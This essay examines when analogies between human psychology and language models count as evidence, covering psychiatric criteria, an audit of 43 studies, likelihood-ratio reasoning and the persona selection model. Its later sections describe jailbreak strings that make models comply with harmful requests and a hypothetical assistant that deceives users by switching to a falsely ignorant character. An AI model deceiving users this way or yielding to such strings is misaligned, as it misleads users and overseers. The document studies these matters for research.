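A reader commenting on *Failure by Analogy* defends even loose analogies as a source of guesses, as long as someone tests the guesses. Birds flap their wings, so it was reasonable to try flapping in a flying machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates analogies that make an idea worth investigating from those that make it more probable. An engineer can use psychology freely to get ideas for experiments, but she needs a stricter standard to rely on a likeness before testing it.

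### Three criteria from psychiatry

Schulz and Scheuber propose a stricter standard for when an experiment on an AI system can be evidence about a process in patients with mental disorders. In 2025, for example, Ben-Zion and others gave GPT-4 an anxiety questionnaire. After GPT-4 read a story about a traumatic event, its score rose to a level that indicates high anxiety in people. The score fell after it then read a relaxation exercise. GPT-4 may have been in a state that resembles anxiety, or it may have given the answers that its training text made likely after such a story.

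The cause criterion requires evidence that something changed in the model and that its history caused the change. The best comparison is an identical copy without that history. Researchers should also test for changes in the model's abilities or choices, not only its questionnaire score, and check whether any change lasts into a new conversation. GPT-4's weights never changed, so a new conversation would have removed the effect.

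The alternatives criterion requires researchers to rule out explanations that involve no process shared with people. Schulz and Scheuber take this idea from tests of brain injury, where a patient can get a low memory score because of poor concentration or deliberate failure. The most important alternative for a language model is that it is extrapolating from its training text, which describes how people behave after trauma and how they fill in questionnaires. The model may also be playing a character or favoring certain answer options, or its weights may have general damage.

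The correspondence criterion requires results that fit one theory of the human process and not its rivals. Learned helplessness shows how hard such results can be to get. In 1967, Seligman and Maier reported that dogs given shocks they could not control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. The dogs might have learned that their actions made no difference. Or passivity might be the default response to long shocks, and animals learn to suppress it when they have control. Both theories predict the same behavior in ordinary shock experiments.

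In 2005, Amat and others tested the two theories against each other by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while they turned a wheel to end shocks. The rats learned to use the wheel, but a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control. This fits the theory that passivity is the default, because the silenced region normally suppresses it. If passivity came from learning that actions make no difference, these rats should not have been passive.

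### Description and consequences

How a state gets into a model also matters. A state induced by description comes from text that names or illustrates it, such as a trauma story or an instruction to act anxious. A state induced by consequences comes from what follows the model's own actions, such as rewards that no longer depend on what it does, and nothing in the input names the state. Researchers can also change a model's weights or internal activity directly.

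People can learn the same thing in different ways, with different effects. Olsson and Phelps gave some people a shock after showing them a face, let others watch someone else receive the shock, and told a third group that a shock would follow the face. All three groups later showed fear of the face. When it appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, only the first two groups still reacted.

Descriptions are a particular problem with language models, because text that describes a state also makes certain answers likely. Schulz and Scheuber suggest two tests. If the input is in the context, researchers can ask models from other developers to forecast the result for a person who reads the same text. If training has changed the weights, researchers can give the training examples, or a description of them, to a copy of the model without that training. If this copy behaves like the trained one,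 reading the material was enough to produce the effect.

In a forecast of the anxiety experiment, three models from other developers correctly predicted the direction and approximate size of both the rise and the fall in GPT-4's score. The experiment therefore can't show whether GPT-4 had an anxiety-like state, because the same scores would be expected with or without one. Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment on newer models and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation exercise than any forecast had predicted. They consider this a good starting point for examining the model's internals, but not evidence of anxiety.

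### The audit of 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber applied their criteria to 43 published studies that used psychiatric terms for a machine or induced a comparable state in one:

| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 11 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Alternatives | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Correspondence | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 |

The alternatives criterion did not apply to one study, so that row adds up to 42. "Contradicted" means a study's own data supported an alternative explanation. In 12 of the 13 studies rated "contradicted", a description, an instruction or a change in the wording of the input was enough to produce at least part of the effect.

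None of the studies tested for extrapolation from training text and ruled it out. In nine of them, extrapolation could not explain the results, because the machine had never trained on text or because every condition used the same input. Another seven measured models without inducing any state. The remaining 27 did not test for extrapolation, and many of the states they report may therefore have nothing to do with it.

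Three studies compared rival psychiatric theories, but none of the comparisons was conclusive. Fradkin and others tested two theories of disorganized speech in psychosis, and their results fit neither one alone. Chalmers and others compared theories of depression but counted symptoms afterwards instead of working out what each theory predicted. Schulz's own preprint on learned helplessness used 16 pairs of identical small language models. Both models in a pair performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one model's rewards depended on its actions. That model later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. This is good evidence that control over rewards mattered, but Schulz had not tested whether a description of the same history would have the same effect.

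Two language models coded the studies, and no person has checked their work. The models agreed on the overall class of 41 of the 43 studies, but less often on the alternatives criterion. The audit is therefore better evidence that this research lacks certain tests than that any individual rating is correct.

### Reasoning from people to models

A psychiatrist who experiments on a model wants to learn about people, whereas an engineer who uses psychology to plan training wants to learn about the model. The cause criterion applies to both, so the engineer also needs a matching untreated model for comparison, as the relapse tests on Gemma showed.

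An engineer who claims that people and a model share a mechanism has to rule out extrapolation from text, because the model could produce the human pattern from descriptions of people. If she only wants to predict what the model will write, she doesn't have to rule it out, and the model's imitation of those descriptions is a reason to expect her prediction to succeed. For example, she could correctly predict that an assistant's anxiety score will rise after a story about a car crash, whether or not anything in the model resembles anxiety.

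Schulz and Scheuber make the same distinction for psychiatrists. They suggest treating a trial of psychotherapy on a language model as a forecast of how patients will respond, which researchers can check in people. When the result is easier to predict from text, the trial is more useful as a forecast but reveals less about whether the model and patients share a process.

A prediction based on the model's imitation of people covers only what the model writes, not what training does to its weights. Poor measurement can mislead even an engineer who makes no claim about mechanism. For example, if a model tends to choose the first option and the test always lists the humanlike answer first, her prediction that the model will answer as people do will hold in the test but not in use.

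A researcher doesn't need a complete theory of the human process to forecast how a model will learn. Shah and Varma argue that when researchers use language models to predict people, accurate prediction matters more than explanation, and that success on many tasks justifies more confidence on the next. The same reasoning applies when researchers use people to predict models, provided that the next task is similar to the earlier ones. Knowing the mechanism helps researchers see where a forecast will fail, as with the timing of recovery in Palit and colleagues' networks.

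Schulz and Scheuber list effects of the training procedure, such as forgetting, among the alternative explanations that psychiatrists have to exclude. These effects make an experiment less useful to a psychiatrist but can be what an engineer needs, because they may predict the model's behavior better than the human finding did. The engineer also depends more than the psychiatrist on the human finding being true, since it is a premise of her argument. If she expects overtraining to produce habits in a model, the repeated failures to find this effect in people weaken her case before she runs any experiment.

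### How much a successful prediction is worth

A successful prediction often says less about a shared cause than it seems to. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after = odds before × P(result | shared cause) / P(result | no shared cause)

Statisticians call this fraction the likelihood ratio. Suppose the engineer with the twenty rules for customer service predicts that the assistant will break the middle rules most often. She gives this result a probability of 0.8 if the assistant and people share a cause. If they don't, she gives it 0.5, because the middle rules might be harder to follow. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6.

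If she initially thought a shared cause was 20% probable, a successful prediction raises its odds from 0.25 to 0.4 and its probability to 29%. If the prediction fails, the ratio is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and the probability falls to 9%, so in this example a failure is more informative than a success.

Five independent successes of this kind would multiply the odds by about 10. But tests on five similar assistants would not be independent, because the middle rules might be hard for all of them. Shuffling the rules, as she planned, would help more because it removes this explanation. If the result then has only a 0.05 probability without a shared cause, the likelihood ratio is 16, and a single success raises the probability of a shared cause from 20% to 80%.

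A good rival explanation makes the result more probable even if there is no shared cause, which lowers the likelihood ratio. For example, most networks would probably show savings (faster relearning of forgotten material) whether or not their memory resembles human memory. If the probability of savings is 0.9 in both cases, the ratio is 1, and finding them doesn't change the odds of a shared cause. A developer can still use the result to predict whether a model will relearn quickly.

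### Choosing the analogy after the result

The ratio of 1.6 applies only if the engineer chose her prediction before she saw the result. Suppose instead that she knows of three ways to apply the human finding. The list could correspond to the rules in the context, to the order of the fine-tuning examples, or to the order of messages in a conversation. She doesn't know which is right, so she tries all three and reports one that fits.

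Without a shared cause, each version has a probability of 0.5 of fitting. With one, the right version has a probability of 0.8, and the others still have 0.5. If the three outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one fits is

1 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.95 with a shared cause

1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.875 without one

The likelihood ratio is now only 1.09. It keeps falling as the number of versions grows:

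| Versions to choose from | At least one fits, shared cause | At least one fits, no shared cause | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.875 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.969 | 1.02 |

Leaving out the failures can even make evidence against a shared cause look like evidence for it. Suppose that exactly one of the three versions fits, and each was equally likely to be the right one. With a shared cause, the probability of these results is 0.2 if the version that fits is the right one and 0.05 if either of the others is, for an average of 0.1. Without a shared cause, it is 0.125. The ratio is 0.8, so the full results count slightly against a shared cause.

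Sometimes psychology offers a comparison for every possible outcome. Training Gemma to be calm could count as reinterpreting a situation or as hiding a feeling, depending on what happened to the internal signs of distress. One of the two comparisons will always fit, so a fit is equally likely whether or not Gemma learns as people do (a likelihood ratio of 1).

To avoid this problem, researchers can write down the human finding, its counterpart in the model and the measurement before they run the test. Zhou did so for the main comparison in the experiment on savings. Gupta and colleagues also wrote down their predictions about relapse beforehand, so the two that failed are informative. An analogy that researchers think of after a test can still lead to a new prediction, and a test of that prediction on new data counts fully as evidence.

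### Should researchers think of the assistant as a person?

Marks and colleagues defend reasoning about an AI assistant as if it were a person, but they apply this only to the character, not to the network that simulates it. To write the Assistant's replies, the network has to represent the Assistant's character, so the Assistant's traits should help predict what it will do in new situations. Marks and colleagues also use ideas about people to predict the effects of training. For example, a developer might want an assistant to keep its instructions secret. Training it to say that it doesn't know them would reward a lie, which might make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. The developer could avoid this risk by training it to say that it can't reveal them.

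There are several counterexamples to the idea that language models behave like people. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and have failed to count the letters in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the equation was correct, answered that it was not, and then corrected itself. Certain strings of garbled text can make a model comply with harmful requests, although no person would find the text persuasive.

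Marks and colleagues reply that the network is portraying a humanlike character but lacks the ability to do it well. Similarly, a character in a novel may give the wrong boiling point for water because the author doesn't know the right one. They compare the contradictory answer about 3 + 5 to the performance of an actor given inconsistent stage directions, and the garbled text to what an author might write while drunk.

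These replies are plausible, but they make the persona selection model harder to test. If humanlike behavior is attributed to the character and strange behavior to the network's limits, almost any behavior fits the model, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. If limited ability explains the mistakes, they should become rarer as models improve. Letter counting with reasoning turned on has become very accurate, but nearly every theory of language models would predict that.

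Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant's character explains. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that assigned it a task it liked if a coin came up heads and a harmful task if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the pretrained version usually gave the two about equal probability. The result was part of the user's message, so the Assistant's preferences seem to have influenced text outside its own replies. The network may have acquired similar preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have affected the other characters the network simulates.

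They also describe how an assistant could deceive users without portraying a dishonest character. Suppose developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to portray Alice, a character who knows about the Olympics and lies about knowing. Or it could switch to Bob, a character whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the subject comes up. Bob is honest and Alice never answers, so someone who looked only for a dishonest character would miss the deception.

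Binz and colleagues found that fine-tuning makes models less humanlike. This weakens predictions based on typical human data, especially if the gap between models and people keeps growing. It does not refute the persona selection model, because the study compared models with ordinary participants in experiments, and the Assistant is supposed to be an unusually knowledgeable and helpful character. A person playing that role would also answer differently from most participants.

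Other researchers prefer to study models as alien minds, using methods borrowed from research on animals. The primatologist Frans de Waal noted that scientists once thought other primates were much worse than people at recognizing faces, because their tests had mostly used human faces. The animals turned out to be excellent at recognizing their own kind. Similarly, a personality questionnaire may reveal little about a model that can portray many characters, because the wording of the questions influences which character it portrays. These researchers recommend exploring a model's behavior informally before designing experiments, and working with what it learned to do, which is to continue text. They accept that comparisons with people can suggest useful hypotheses, but they want researchers to state exactly which comparison they are making.

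Alex Turner and Quintin Pope see human learning as important evidence about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. They helped develop shard theory, which holds that rewards gradually build many separate influences on a learner's decisions, and that these influences become its values. Most people come to care about others, and some about animals, so studying how this happens might show how to produce similar concern in an AI system.

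Critics reply that evolution shaped human concern for others and will not shape AI systems. Defenders answer that evolution also shaped birds, yet the principles that keep birds in the air apply to planes, which did not evolve and can lift far more. They conclude that nobody can rule out a similar transfer from people to AI without knowing how human values form. By Norton's standard, this is a good reason to study how those values form, but not yet a reason to expect a model to develop the same concern for others, because nobody can explain how people come to care about one another as well as aerodynamics explains why the comparison between birds and planes works.
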